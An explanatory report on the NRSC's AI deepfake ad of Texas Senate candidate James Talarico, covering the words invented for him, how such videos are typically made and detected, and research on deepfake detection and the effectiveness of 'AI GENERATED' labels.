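The NRSC defended the ad as accurate. Its communications director, Joanna Rodriguez, told CNN that Democrats were "panicking after hearing James Talarico's own words," and said almost the same thing to Reuters. A source familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale, "These are Talarico's real words," and added, "all we have done is visualize them for voters."

This is true of 143 words but not of the other 30, so "all we have done" is false. When Dale raised the additional remarks, the source had no comment. The committee does not seem to have explained them anywhere else.

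Few journalists emphasized the invented remarks, and several summaries of the ad omit them. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) stated, "The posts were real. Talarico reading them was not." PolitiFact's *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) drew the same distinction. Both are correct, but a reader would assume that the synthetic Talarico only reads his posts. The Washington Examiner, which had the story first, wrote that he "narrates" his past tweets. Reuters even quoted "So true. So true" but described the ad as Talarico "reciting social media posts he wrote years ago," so its readers could reasonably think that he had once posted those words. Common Dreams was clearer, quoting two of the remarks and noting that the real Talarico never smiled and reminisced over the posts.

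Hany Farid, the Berkeley professor who had criticized the Schumer ad, made an objection that would apply even if the ad had no invented remarks. If the posts are real, he told Dale, "seeing the candidate read them lands differently and can reasonably be categorized as deceptive." A written post has no tone of voice, so when the synthetic Talarico beams while reading about terrorism, he gives viewers an impression of his attitude that the real Talarico never gave them.

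Viewers know that a menacing narrator in an attack ad speaks for the other side, but in this ad they attribute the delivery to Talarico. A defender could still argue, with some force, that campaigns have always added tone to their opponents' words, and that few people call a quotation fake because a narrator makes it sound sinister. The objection to the 30 invented words is simpler because it doesn't depend on a theory of how performance affects an audience. The committee had the synthetic Talarico say things for which there is no source, then said it had only visualized his words. It could have cut all six remarks and still quoted the posts in full.

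Satire would have been a better defense, but the NRSC could hardly have called the ad satire while insisting that viewers were hearing Talarico's own words. Satire exaggerates, and the committee wanted voters to believe that he really was as radical as the ad made him sound. Still, the "dramatic reading," the echo voice and the scream all suggest satire, and other Republicans have used the argument. According to Reuters, a note at the end of Paxton's ad of Cornyn dancing with Crockett said that some of its AI content was "satire that does not represent real events."

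A deepfake from the campaign of Representative Mike Collins of Georgia went further in inventing a politician's words. In it, Senator Jon Ossoff appears to say that he has "only seen a farm on Instagram." Voters who look up that line will find nothing and may begin to doubt the rest of the ad. Most of the Talarico ad's script is genuine, which counts in the NRSC's favor but also makes the invented part harder to detect. A voter who looks up the script will find five real posts and then have little reason to check "Oh I love this one too!"

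### What Talarico said about the posts himself

Days before the ad appeared, the real Talarico told the New York Times that he would probably have phrased the old posts differently. He also named the principles he still held: "that racism is immoral and wrong, that trans people deserve dignity and equality." The ad instead portrays him as loving every word of the posts. National Review's *New York Times Reporters Downplay Talarico's Radicalism* (2026) responded to the Times article on about March 9, two days before the NRSC released the ad, so he can't have been replying to it in the interview.

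National Review's writer complained that the reporters had let Talarico distance himself from his most incendiary remarks without telling readers how he would have put them. He thought the remarks were "crystal clear in their meaning." The complaint is fair, because Talarico gave up little by regretting only the phrasing and keeping the principle. In February he was still defending "God is nonbinary" with a verse from Galatians. The deepfake's approval of the posts is therefore not far from his real position, but the committee added a delight that he is not known to have expressed.

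Talarico repeated his position on the Saturday after the release, at the South by Southwest festival in Austin. An interviewer asked about his 2020 posts on racism as a virus, which are not in the ad. He answered that he might word such statements differently, "but the values that I hold are still the same," according to Fox News (2026). He also said that his critics were taking him out of context by leaving off the start or end of his statements. The NRSC did this to the thread on radicalization, but in the six remarks it added words.

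By late May, Talarico had moved further from the synthetic version of himself. On May 27, the day after Paxton won the Republican runoff, he told CBS News that he "certainly" regretted some statements, and accused Paxton of clipping his "cringey comments." Soave (2026), in *James Talarico Regrets Going Full Woke*, took the word "cringey" as a sign of how far politics had shifted since 2021. The word is also close to the reaction that Flugrath thought the scream was meant to produce. Talarico also told CBS that some of his remarks had "missed the mark," Fox News reported. In an ABC News interview the same day, he again called his comments about God provocative, according to Paulsen (2026), in *Talarico walks back comments on religion and gender after Paxton's win*. He did not address the posts in the NRSC's ad individually, so it is unclear which of them he regretted.

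Flugrath recalled that Senate Republicans had once circulated a real clip of Talarico saying that Christ is "the immigrant deported without due process." Talarico reposted it with the words "I approve this message," which candidates use to endorse their own ads. He could not have done the same with the deepfake, because he would have been approving six remarks that someone else wrote for him.

His campaign nevertheless said little about the invented remarks in March. In its first statement, to the Washington Examiner, it complained of "stale attacks" and did not mention AI. In later statements to CNN and Reuters, his spokesman accused Republicans of making deepfakes to mislead Texans but didn't cite a particular line. Talarico made a more specific complaint in September about a different AI ad, from Paxton, which he said had put "words in my mouth," according to CBS News' *James Talarico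 says Ken Paxton is "lying to the people of Texas"* (2026).

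## The synthetic face and voice

The synthetic Talarico stands in front of a flag, beaming, and speaks into the camera. As he reads his posts, their text appears on the screen, sometimes covering his mouth. He wears a blazer and an open collar, as a candidate might in a short video of his own.

Reuters described the flag behind him as a Texas flag, while the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2026), in an article about AI in campaigns, described it as an American one. Reuters is probably right. The two flags have the same colors, and he blocks part of the one behind him, so someone watching quickly could easily mistake the Texas flag for the American one. The Chronicle also described the posts as five years old, but one is from 2013.

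### What the NRSC disclosed about the production

The NRSC disclosed almost nothing about how it made the video. In its press release, it wrote that it had created the video "in part using artificial intelligence software," much as it had for the Schumer ad. The anonymous source who defended the ad to Dale called the software "a modern tool." Neither the committee nor the main press accounts name the tool, a vendor or a price. It is also unclear which pictures and recordings of Talarico went into the video.

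Republicans have discussed the cost of such ads only in general terms. The Bulwark reported that after the Schumer ad, the committee boasted to reporters that AI let skilled operatives produce "effective content" faster and more cheaply. Adrian Shelley of the advocacy group Public Citizen told Tuquero that before AI, a campaign would have needed "a full movie studio" to make such fakes, and that they would still have been easy to spot.

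A fake voice can be cheap to make. In January 2024, a robocall in President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. The political consultant behind it paid a magician $150 for the audio, according to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). The magician used ElevenLabs, which offers voice cloning from $5 a month. The NRSC's ad must have cost more, since somebody also had to write the script, generate the video and edit it, but the software may have been a small part of the bill.

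Campaign finance filings are unlikely to show which software was used to make the ad. A Washington Post analysis, quoted in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), found that around 30 political action committees and parties had reported payments to OpenAI. The Republican National Committee, which is separate from the NRSC, spent the most, at roughly $9,700. Consultants told the Post that the filings understate how much campaigns use AI. If a committee hires an outside firm, its filings would normally show the payment to the firm but not which software the firm used.

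Outsiders can sometimes tell from a video which tool made it. In February 2026, The Texas Tribune advised readers suspicious of a video to ask Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether Google's software had made it. Google adds an invisible watermark, SynthID, to the images, video and audio its tools generate. Fact-checkers at Snopes found this watermark in a fake photo of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). Gemini also detected the use of Google's software in a picture of Talarico as a woman that Governor Abbott posted in June.

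CNN, Reuters and PolitiFact did not report running this check on the NRSC's ad. Finding the watermark would at least partly identify the tool used to make it. Its absence would mean little, because Gemini can't identify content from other companies' generators. The Tribune also suggested a reverse image search on single frames, which might find the original if the committee started from a published photograph of Talarico.

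### How producers usually make such a video

The usual way to make a deepfake video in 2025 and 2026 is to clone the voice, animate a portrait to match it, and then edit the result. The NRSC may have worked differently.

For the voice, the producer gives a text-to-speech system a script and a recording of the person, and the system generates speech from the script in a voice resembling the person's. It needs very little recorded material. Barrington and her colleagues used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people from just two recordings each, then generated 32 clips per person from written transcripts. If the NRSC used a system like this, the 30 invented words were no harder to produce than the 143 from Talarico's posts, since the producer only had to type the words either way.

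To make the video, the producer gives another model a still image of the person, the finished audio and a written description of the scene. The *LongCat-Video-Avatar 1.6 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese delivery and technology company Meituan, describes one such system. The system is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a video emerges. The still image keeps the face recognizable, and the audio determines how the mouth moves.

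These influences can conflict. When Meituan's engineers gave the audio too much weight, the lips turned unnaturally red and the teeth slightly green. Reducing the weight made both problems less visible. The company also asked people to compare its system's videos with those from commercial products, including HeyGen, Kling Avatar and OmniHuman. They preferred OmniHuman's latest version, and Meituan's system came second. A political committee could therefore choose from several competing services without needing its own engineers.

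A single official photograph may be enough to make a political deepfake. In November 2025, a Republican opponent of Senator Jon Ossoff shared a fake video of him that appeared to be made from his official Senate portrait, according to Duke (2025) in *Video of Senator Jon Ossoff Saying He Voted To Keep Government Shutdown*.

The NRSC could also have started from real footage of Talarico and changed only his mouth and voice. Reuters called the figure "computer-altered," which fits that method, but Dale wrote that AI had "fabricated" it. Neither gave evidence about the technique, and both were probably using the words loosely.

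In the last stage, an editor adds everything else, which for this ad meant the narrator, the text of the posts, the echo voice, the scream, the committee's logo and the label. None of these requires AI, which may be all the NRSC meant by "in part."

### Why Talarico was easy to imitate

The podcasts, sermons and speeches that made Talarico known provide far more video than any of these tools need. The extra footage still helps a producer, because a person can sound quite different across recordings.

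The same person can sound different from one recording to the next. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played 1,290 listeners pairs of recordings featuring the voices of 100 public figures and asked whether the same person was speaking. When both recordings were real and came from the same person on different occasions, listeners answered "same" only 69 percent of the time. The NRSC had hours of Talarico available, so it could look for a recording with little background noise and a tone that suited the script, whereas a producer with one poor clip has to accept how the politician sounded that day. The NRSC could be just as selective with pictures of his face, since someone who regularly talks to the camera leaves many sharp, well-lit ones from the front.

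### More than a minute of speech

Long synthetic videos used to be hard to make. Most video generation models produce clips of only five to ten seconds, according to *LeapTalk* (2026), a paper on talking-head videos. Systems that animate a portrait from audio could run a little longer, but *StableAvatar* (Tu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that those available at the time ran for less than 15 seconds before bodies became distorted and faces began to change.

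The trouble arises because these systems commonly extend a video by generating a short clip and then continuing from its last few frames. Any small flaw in those frames carries into the next clip, which adds flaws of its own. Meituan's engineers gave the example of lips that redden as the video goes on. *Live Avatar* (2025) lists other symptoms, including shifting colors and a face that gradually stops resembling the original person.

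Tu and colleagues blamed the way earlier systems handled sound. The underlying video models had learned nothing about audio, so feeding them speech introduced a small error into each clip. Their system adjusts the audio signal at every step of the noise removal, and in August 2025 they reported videos of over three minutes. By November 2026, Meituan was reporting videos of more than ten minutes. A minute of continuous speech was therefore possible but still fairly new in March 2026, which fits Dale's observation that no earlier NRSC fake had talked for so long.

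The NRSC may not have needed a minute of continuous video, however, because it could have generated each of the five readings separately and joined them. The ad has about 200 words in 85 seconds, or roughly 140 words a minute. At that pace, the longest reading takes about 20 seconds and the shortest about five. Tu and colleagues warned that joining clips causes abrupt transitions, but viewers expect a break when a speaker moves from one post to the next, and the echo voice would help to cover the transition. Dale did not mention whether the ad has cuts.

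### Farid's assessment

Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, told Dale in an email that "the face and voice are very good." He noticed "a slight misalignment between audio and video" but otherwise found the ad "hyper-realistic." He did not think most people would immediately know it was fake.

In the email Dale quoted, Farid did not give a measurement or identify when sound and picture diverged, so he may have been judging by eye. His comment about most people is a prediction, but he is well placed to make it because he co-authored the study of voice clones with Barrington and her colleagues. The word "immediately" matters because some viewers who were fooled at first may have started to wonder when the man on the screen called his own post touching.

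Analysts can check lip synchronization, the match between mouth movements and speech, by going frame by frame through sounds that require a particular mouth shape. English speakers close their lips for "p," "b" and "m," and touch their upper teeth with their lower lip for "f" and "v." In the ad, the speaker's lips should close twice during "Planned Parenthood." During "best for last," they should close for the "b," and the lower lip should then touch the upper teeth for the "f." If the lips stay open on a "p," the picture and the sound probably did not come from the same performance.

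Software can do something similar for a whole video by shifting the soundtrack slightly forward and back against the picture to find where speech and lip movement fit best. A constant delay proves little, because ordinary editing or uploading can cause one in a real video, but a delay that changes from word to word is much more suspicious. Good timing alone doesn't make a fake convincing. Meituan's engineers found that a mouth could broadly follow the audio and still look tense or exaggerated.

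All of these checks require a visible mouth. When the text of a post covers Talarico's lips, an analyst has to rely on the voice and the rest of the face, and an ordinary viewer loses one of the best chances to notice a mistake. Farid saw a misalignment, so the text can't have covered the mouth the whole time.

There is no evidence that the NRSC put the text there to hide flaws. Flugrath's explanation, that the text makes Talarico harder to read, is also an inference. The committee had an ordinary reason to display the posts, because many people watch online videos with the sound off. It also wanted viewers to know the posts were real.

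### How well people recognize fakes

Some political operatives told Axios in April 2026 that most voters can now tell what is real. Experiments with video give this claim limited support. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people judged a mix of real videos and deepfakes with sound. They were right 76 percent of the time overall, but they mistook 108 of the 390 deepfakes they saw for real videos. They were just as confident about the deepfakes as about the real videos, so those who were wrong had little sense that they were.

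Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, found a similar result with silent clips of celebrities. Their 24 participants accepted about 27 percent of the manipulated clips as authentic. The researchers also recorded brain activity and eye movements, in case people noticed something unconsciously, but neither differed significantly between real videos and deepfakes. Participants identified human look-alikes much more reliably, about 95 percent of the time. On this evidence, an actor who resembled Talarico would have fooled fewer people. But many of the deepfakes came from Celeb-DF, an older collection, and newer ones may well be harder to recognize.

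People do worse when they have only a face or only a voice. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), a review of nine studies of still images, found that many untrained participants did little better than guessing on high-quality synthetic faces. But still images leave out movement, which is where Farid saw the flaw in the NRSC's ad.

Barrington and her colleagues ran two experiments on voice clones. In one, 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each voice was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified about 61 percent of the clones and 67 percent of the real voices, while guessing would have gotten 50 percent right. In the other, 304 people heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. They judged a real recording and a clone of that voice to be the same person about 80 percent of the time.

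Tang and Groh asked the same question about their public figures, and their listeners accepted the clone only 59 percent of the time. Their clones may have been worse, since the two teams used different software, but their listeners were also much less willing to match two real recordings. In both studies, people accepted a clone about five-sixths as often as they accepted a second real recording, so the results are closer than they first appear.

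Other research on voices has found similar results. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that listeners tended to label clones as human, even though the clones were made cheaply from little material. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a short training course changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make them better at identifying those voices.

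Speaker-verification software would not help much with the Talarico ad, because it checks whether a recording resembles a particular person's voice, and a good clone does. Tang and Groh warned that a bank's voice authentication system would probably accept clones that human listeners would think belonged to someone else.

### Would a familiar politician be harder to fake?

None of these experiments used the NRSC's ad, and most asked participants to judge whether what they saw or heard was real. Somebody scrolling through a feed has no such task and will probably notice less. But the ad is longer than most test clips, and Barrington and her colleagues found that people judged longer clips more accurately. The ad also includes hints that it is fake, such as the narrator's introduction and the self-praise.

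It is less clear how much knowing the speaker helps. Earlier research cited by Tang and Groh found that people recognize familiar voices more reliably than unfamiliar ones. In their own experiment, listeners failed to identify the speaker in about 78 percent of trials, so their results mostly describe people listening to strangers. Barrington and her colleagues cited a large study in which people told fabricated political speeches from real ones at least 80 percent of the time, and noted that most listeners know such speakers well. In Arisoy and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants accepted as real about 32 percent of the deepfakes of well-known people, compared with 27 percent of all manipulated clips. Recognizing a face may make people less suspicious of it, but this evidence is weak because the study had only 24 participants and its clips had no sound.

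In March 2026, Talarico was very familiar to some Texans and almost unknown to others. People who had watched his sermons for years knew how he talks and might have noticed a wrong intonation. They also knew his views and were less likely to believe he would make such a video. A voter who had only just heard of him couldn't compare the fake voice with the real one and could judge only whether it sounded human, which Barrington's listeners did poorly. The voters Republicans hoped to turn against Talarico probably knew his voice less well than his followers did.

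## The "AI GENERATED" label

The NRSC labeled the ad "AI GENERATED" and kept the label on screen for almost the full 85 seconds. Critics complained that the label was hard to see. It also gives very little information, even to viewers who do see it.

Dale gave the most detailed description of the label. Soon after the ad begins, the words "AI GENERATED" appear in small text in the bottom right corner, above the NRSC logo, for about three seconds. They are smaller and fainter for more than a minute while the synthetic Talarico speaks. The slightly larger, darker version returns for the last five seconds. Common Dreams called the label "translucent," and Reuters called its font "easy-to-miss."

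Viewers therefore see the more readable version of the label for about eight seconds, less than a tenth of the ad. Those seconds probably coincide with the narrator's two lines, since the closing line has 12 words and would take about five seconds at the ad's pace. If so, the label is harder to read when the synthetic Talarico is talking, which is when viewers need it most. The committee may have had an ordinary reason for this, such as keeping the picture uncluttered while the posts were on screen.

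### What the two words leave out

The "AI GENERATED" label accurately describes the face and the voice but not the posts. Viewers can't tell from the label whether AI made the whole video, only the background, or the words as well. They also can't tell which 143 words Talarico wrote and which 30 he didn't, or that he took no part in the video.

The label's wording is mild. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on images, reviews research in which people correctly associated "AI Generated" with AI-made content but took "Deepfake" or "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguished labels that describe how content was made, as the NRSC's does, from labels that warn it could mislead.

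That choice could also have hurt the committee. In an experiment described in the same review, AI labels reduced trust even in true headlines, because participants assumed that AI had written the entire text. A viewer of the Talarico ad could likewise wrongly conclude that he never wrote the posts. One more sentence, such as one stating that Talarico wrote the posts but did not record the video or make the comments between them, would have prevented both misunderstandings. With that sentence, the committee would also have admitted that the comments were invented.

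The NRSC was more explicit outside the video. It identified the speaker as "AI James Talarico" in its transcript and mentioned in its press release that the ad "includes an AI disclaimer." Unlike reporters, most people who come across a clip on X do not read press releases, so their only hint besides the label is the narrator's phrase "dramatic reading."

In the Texas Republican primary, the Paxton ad with the dancing Cornyn had only a small note about satire at the end, and according to Dale, the Cornyn ad with the fake Hunt had no AI disclosure. The NRSC's label stayed on screen much longer than Paxton's note. Paxton's note was more informative because it told viewers that something on the screen had not happened, but anyone who stopped watching early missed it. The Talarico ad was the most believable of the three, so it most needed a clear label.

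### The dispute over whether it was enough

The anonymous source who defended the ad to Dale said that the committee had stayed "within all legal and ethical parameters." Texas is one of three states that prohibit some election deepfakes even with a warning, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). A label therefore gives less legal protection in Texas than in most states that regulate election deepfakes.

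Many political consultants would agree with the source on ethics. The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) asked its members about ads made entirely with AI. According to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), 68 percent of Republican consultants called such an ad ethical if it carried a disclosure, and only 20 percent if it did not. Among Democratic consultants, the figures were 56 and 11 percent. The question was about AI ads in general, so a consultant could approve of labeled AI ads and still object to a fake opponent or a faint label. In the same survey, the AAPC's *2026 Member Survey* (2026), a majority supported more regulation of AI.

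Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, saw the label as a sign of a developing norm. She told Dale that campaigns were starting to treat synthetic media as something they can use openly "as long as viewers are told what they're seeing." She thought they might have learned from earlier cases in which hiding its use made campaigns look dishonest.

There is little evidence for such a norm. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) collected websites, emails and X posts from the campaigns of candidates for US office between 2023 and 2025. They checked a random sample of 505 X posts with images that their software had identified as AI-generated, and found no disclosure in any of the images or captions. In all the website text they searched, they found only one statement acknowledging AI content.

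Those numbers probably make campaigns look somewhat worse than they were. When Gueorguieva and colleagues tested their image detector on 340 pictures, half of them human-made, it wrongly flagged 5.2 percent of the total, or about one in ten of the human-made ones. It flagged only about 6 percent of images in the campaign data, so many of the 505 may have been ordinary pictures that needed no label. Still, some were surely AI-generated, and none had a disclosure. The data also end in 2025, before the Talarico ad, and cover candidates' text and still images, not party committees' videos.

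Ridout and Franz (2026), writing with a colleague in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, reported that many of those ads did not disclose the use of AI at all. The AP's Goldin (2026) also reported a lack of disclosure, despite the state laws, in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*. The NRSC therefore disclosed more than many other advertisers did. But Kreps's norm depends on viewers being told, and the remarks Dale quoted don't address whether viewers would see this label.

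Hany Farid, a forensics specialist, did not think that the label "comes close to appropriate disclosure," because an average person scrolling through X or YouTube would not notice it. He added, "I didn't notice when I first looked at the video." This is one person's experience, and an expert looking for flaws may concentrate on the mouth, but if he can miss the label, a distracted voter can too.

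Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, was harsher, telling Common Dreams that the label was "all but invisible" and resembled "an admission of wrongdoing" more than an attempt at transparency. His group wants Congress to ban deceptive political deepfakes and require prominent labels on AI content, so he was unlikely to be satisfied with this label. He is right that it is hard to see, but his claim about the motive is a guess. The committee also announced its use of AI in the press release, which suggests it was not trying to keep that secret.

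### Do viewers notice small labels?

The label's position is conventional. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) also put their labels in the bottom right corner, following design guidelines that recommend it as a compromise between visibility and interference with the picture. They showed 30 people real and AI-generated faces on a monitor for four seconds each and tracked their eye movements. The label was about seven degrees of visual angle from the center of the face, so participants had to look away from the face to read it.

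Participants looked around labeled faces more, making more and shorter fixations than on unlabeled ones, but their total viewing time did not rise. These labels were in white boxes on silent, still portraits, whereas the face in the NRSC's ad moves and talks, and viewers also have the text of the posts to read.

The AAPC's foundation ran an experiment that was closer to a real campaign. It made two versions of a mock mayoral ad, one without AI and one in which AI generated the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Some viewers saw the sentence "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence," and others saw no disclaimer. Many missed the disclaimer in smaller type, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. The article doesn't give the sample size or the share of viewers who missed it. The foundation also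 writes of disclaimers in its own summary, *Disclosed But Not Understood*, that voters "sometimes don't see them at all."

In 2024, New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed about 1,000 people ads for fictional candidates, some with the disclaimers that Michigan and Florida require. As many as 37 percent of those who saw a disclaimer did not recall any wording about AI, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. The disclaimers were full sentences, and the participants were paying at least some attention because they knew they would have to answer questions.

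How long a label stays up may matter less than one would expect. The research company MediaScience tested commercial video ads on 900 Americans, as described in TV Technology's *Study*. Awareness that AI had made the ad was 28 percent higher with a text label during the first three seconds than with no label, and 36 percent higher with a label that stayed up throughout. An icon did less than text. If political ads work the same way, the NRSC's brief opening label may do more to inform viewers than the faint label shown for the following minute.

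No one appears to have tested a label this faint at phone size in a scrolling feed. On a phone, the label in the corner may be closer to the face, but its letters are also smaller. Viewers who miss the label may not recognize the fake on their own. In an experiment summarized in Utah Valley University's *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security Phase II* (2026), 58.7 percent of participants were convinced that synthetic videos were real, and only 16.4 percent correctly identified a deepfake after viewing it.

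### What a label does to belief

The best evidence on viewers who do notice a label comes from *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), which used far more forceful warnings than the NRSC's label. Before the video started, participants read that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video," followed by an explanation of the term.

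In two of their three experiments, participants watched a one-minute video of a fictional local official, John Carter, who seemed to admit taking a bribe. They then rated whether the video was a deepfake and whether Carter was guilty, on scales from -3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). A control group watched a version in which the noise of a slot machine covered the incriminating words. The second experiment, with 275 people, compared several kinds of warning:

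| What participants saw | "Is it a deepfake?" | "Is he guilty?" | Called him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 0.27 | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, warning that deepfakes exist | 0.18 | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, warning about this video | 1.88 | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Control video, no warning | 0.00 | -0.29 | 10.4% |

Of the 34 people who received the specific warning, 28 thought the video was fake. Measured against the control group, the warning also removed a little over 60 percent of the video's effect on guilt ratings. But warned participants still rated Carter substantially guiltier than the control group did, by 0.60 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval, 0.14 to 1.05). The interval is wide because the groups were small.

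Disbelief in the warning may explain only part of the result. The first experiment had 175 participants, 75 of whom saw the deepfake with a warning. Of those 75, 52 accepted that it was fake, but more than half of the 52 still relied on the deepfake to conclude that Carter was guilty.

The third experiment, with 223 people, resembles the Talarico ad most closely. In its two-minute video, an AI-generated vegan influencer talks to her followers and confesses to eating meat. Among those who saw the deepfake without a warning, 87.5 percent believed the story because of the video, compared with 56 percent of those who saw it with a warning.

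Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledged that the setup may have contributed. The people in the videos were fictional, and participants had almost nothing else to judge them by, so some may have treated the confession as part of the story they were supposed to assess. Texas voters could look up Talarico, and many already had an opinion of him.

A larger experiment, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), found much the same pattern. In it, 1,250 people in Britain read an account of a hit-and-run accident. About 1,000 of them then watched a deepfake, just under a minute long, in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video was a deepfake and "likely to be false" had a large effect on whether people thought it was fake, explaining roughly 27 percent of the variation in their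 answers, and a smaller effect on whether they thought the politician was guilty, explaining about 13 percent. Even with the warning, people who saw the video were more inclined to blame him than those who had only read the account.

Daniel Schiff told Reuters that research suggests disclaimers don't stop false ads from persuading voters. In these experiments, a clear warning shown in advance didn't eliminate the fake's influence, but it did weaken it considerably. The NRSC ad instead had the words "AI GENERATED" in a corner.

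Labels may also do little to change how people feel about a politician. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Michael Hameleers and his colleagues with more than 3,000 participants in the United States and the Netherlands, some of whom saw deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi and a Dutch politician. Viewers found the fakes much less believable than real videos but still thought less of the politicians afterward. A fact-check made them more skeptical of the video but did not repair the damage. Most of the damage faded within a week. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor similarly said that people who see a public figure saying something bad may keep the negative feeling even when they know the ad is synthetic.

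An older study, *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues, 2024), is more encouraging about labels. Its 204 participants watched videos of President Biden labeled as containing either actual or deepfake statements. They later remembered correctly which was which for 93.8 percent of the deepfakes and 84.2 percent of the real videos. Remembering that a video is fake is a good start, but it isn't the same as being unaffected by it. The labels also described the statements, and neither would fit the Talarico ad, a fake video that mixes real statements with invented ones.

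This mixture makes it hard to apply any of the experiments directly. Clark and Lewandowsky could treat all of a deepfake's influence as a failure of the warning, because the confession was made up. But Talarico did write the posts, and a voter who dislikes them after watching the ad hasn't been fooled about their content. An ideal label would cancel the effect of the six remarks and the delighted delivery without changing that reaction. None of these experiments tested whether a label can do that, and "AI GENERATED" gives viewers no way to separate the two effects themselves.

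Research on written persuasion is the closest comparison for the posts. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read policy messages. More than nine in ten believed the label, but it did not significantly change how much the messages shifted their views. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 97.8 percent of participants who saw an AI label on a chatbot remembered it afterward, but the chatbot changed their opinions as much as it did without a label. Telling participants that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce its effect. The closest thing to such a disclosure in the Talarico ad is the NRSC logo under the label, which helps only viewers who know what the letters stand for.

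### Does a label hurt the sponsor?

A political committee might keep a label small because it expects to lose votes with a clear one. A study by the AAPC's foundation offers some support for that concern. Viewers recorded their reactions as they watched, and their approval of the message "declined sharply" as soon as the disclaimer appeared, even in the version that contained no AI. Disclaimers in larger type reduced trust more, and people who knew less about technology reacted more strongly.

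The AAPC represents the consultants who have to write these disclaimers, and its director of advocacy used the results to criticize state laws. But the 2024 experiment at New York University had similar results. According to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*, participants rated candidates "less trustworthy and less appealing" when their ads had AI disclaimers, and after attack ads they trusted the target more than the attacker. The experiment's lead researcher, Scott Brennen, said in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that the labels hurt candidates who used AI.

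MediaScience found no such penalty for commercial ads. No label significantly changed brand choice or brand attitudes. According to Marketing Dive, about 70 percent of people who saw a text label liked the ad, compared with 63 percent who saw no label. MediaScience also develops an AI video platform, so it has an interest in this result. The two findings don't necessarily conflict. People have more reason to suspect a trick in a political ad than in a commercial, and the AAPC's disclaimer included the word "manipulated," which suggests intent to deceive. Even in larger type, the NRSC's milder wording would probably have hurt the NRSC less than the AAPC's sentence would have.

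The committee also risked less than the candidates in these experiments. Participants in the New York University experiment could rate a named attacker less favorably. In March 2026 the Republicans had no nominee in Texas yet and the NRSC was not on the ballot, so a viewer who resented the ad could blame the party but not a particular opponent of Talarico's.

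## The release, the spread and the rules that applied

The NRSC released the ad on Wednesday, March 11, 2026. The Washington Examiner published an exclusive preview at 6:44 p.m. Eastern time, and the committee posted the video on X the same day. The committee also put out a press release with a transcript and a link. The time of the X post is unknown, but the Examiner wrote that it had seen the ad first, so its article probably appeared before the post or at about the same time.

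An exclusive like this gives the outlet a story ahead of its competitors and gives the campaign first-day coverage built around its own material. In its headline, the Examiner described Republicans as using Talarico's "words against him," which is close to how the committee wanted people to see the ad, but it also called the ad a deepfake. The article included a reply from Talarico's press secretary, JT Ennis, who said that Cornyn, Paxton and "the billionaires who prop them up" were scared of Talarico.

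Public Citizen responded the same day with *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections*, in which its co-president, Robert Weissman, called the ad "a disgrace" and told the NRSC to take it down immediately. If the Examiner's article did come first, the statement followed within about five hours. There is no sign that the committee removed the video.

X is the only platform where the committee is known to have posted the ad. In an article about a later ad, Common Dreams (2026) wrote that the March video had appeared on the Senate GOP's "official social media channels." The plural may mean that the committee also used other platforms, or it may be loose wording, since the outlet's March article mentions only X. When Hany Farid criticized the label, he spoke of people scrolling through "X/YouTube," but he was describing how people watch videos, which isn't evidence that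 the ad was on YouTube.

### Reach and spending

It is unclear how many people watched the ad. CNN, Reuters and The Bulwark gave no view count. Two view figures from the same race are easily mistaken for the ad's, but they refer to other material. Common Dreams reported 1.3 million views for a March X post by the Republican National Committee's research account. That post quoted a podcast exchange so selectively that Talarico, asked what he loved apart from family and friends, seemed to answer only "Trans children." Tuquero wrote that an online ad released in June by the conservative group Citizens for Sanity had been "viewed millions of times."

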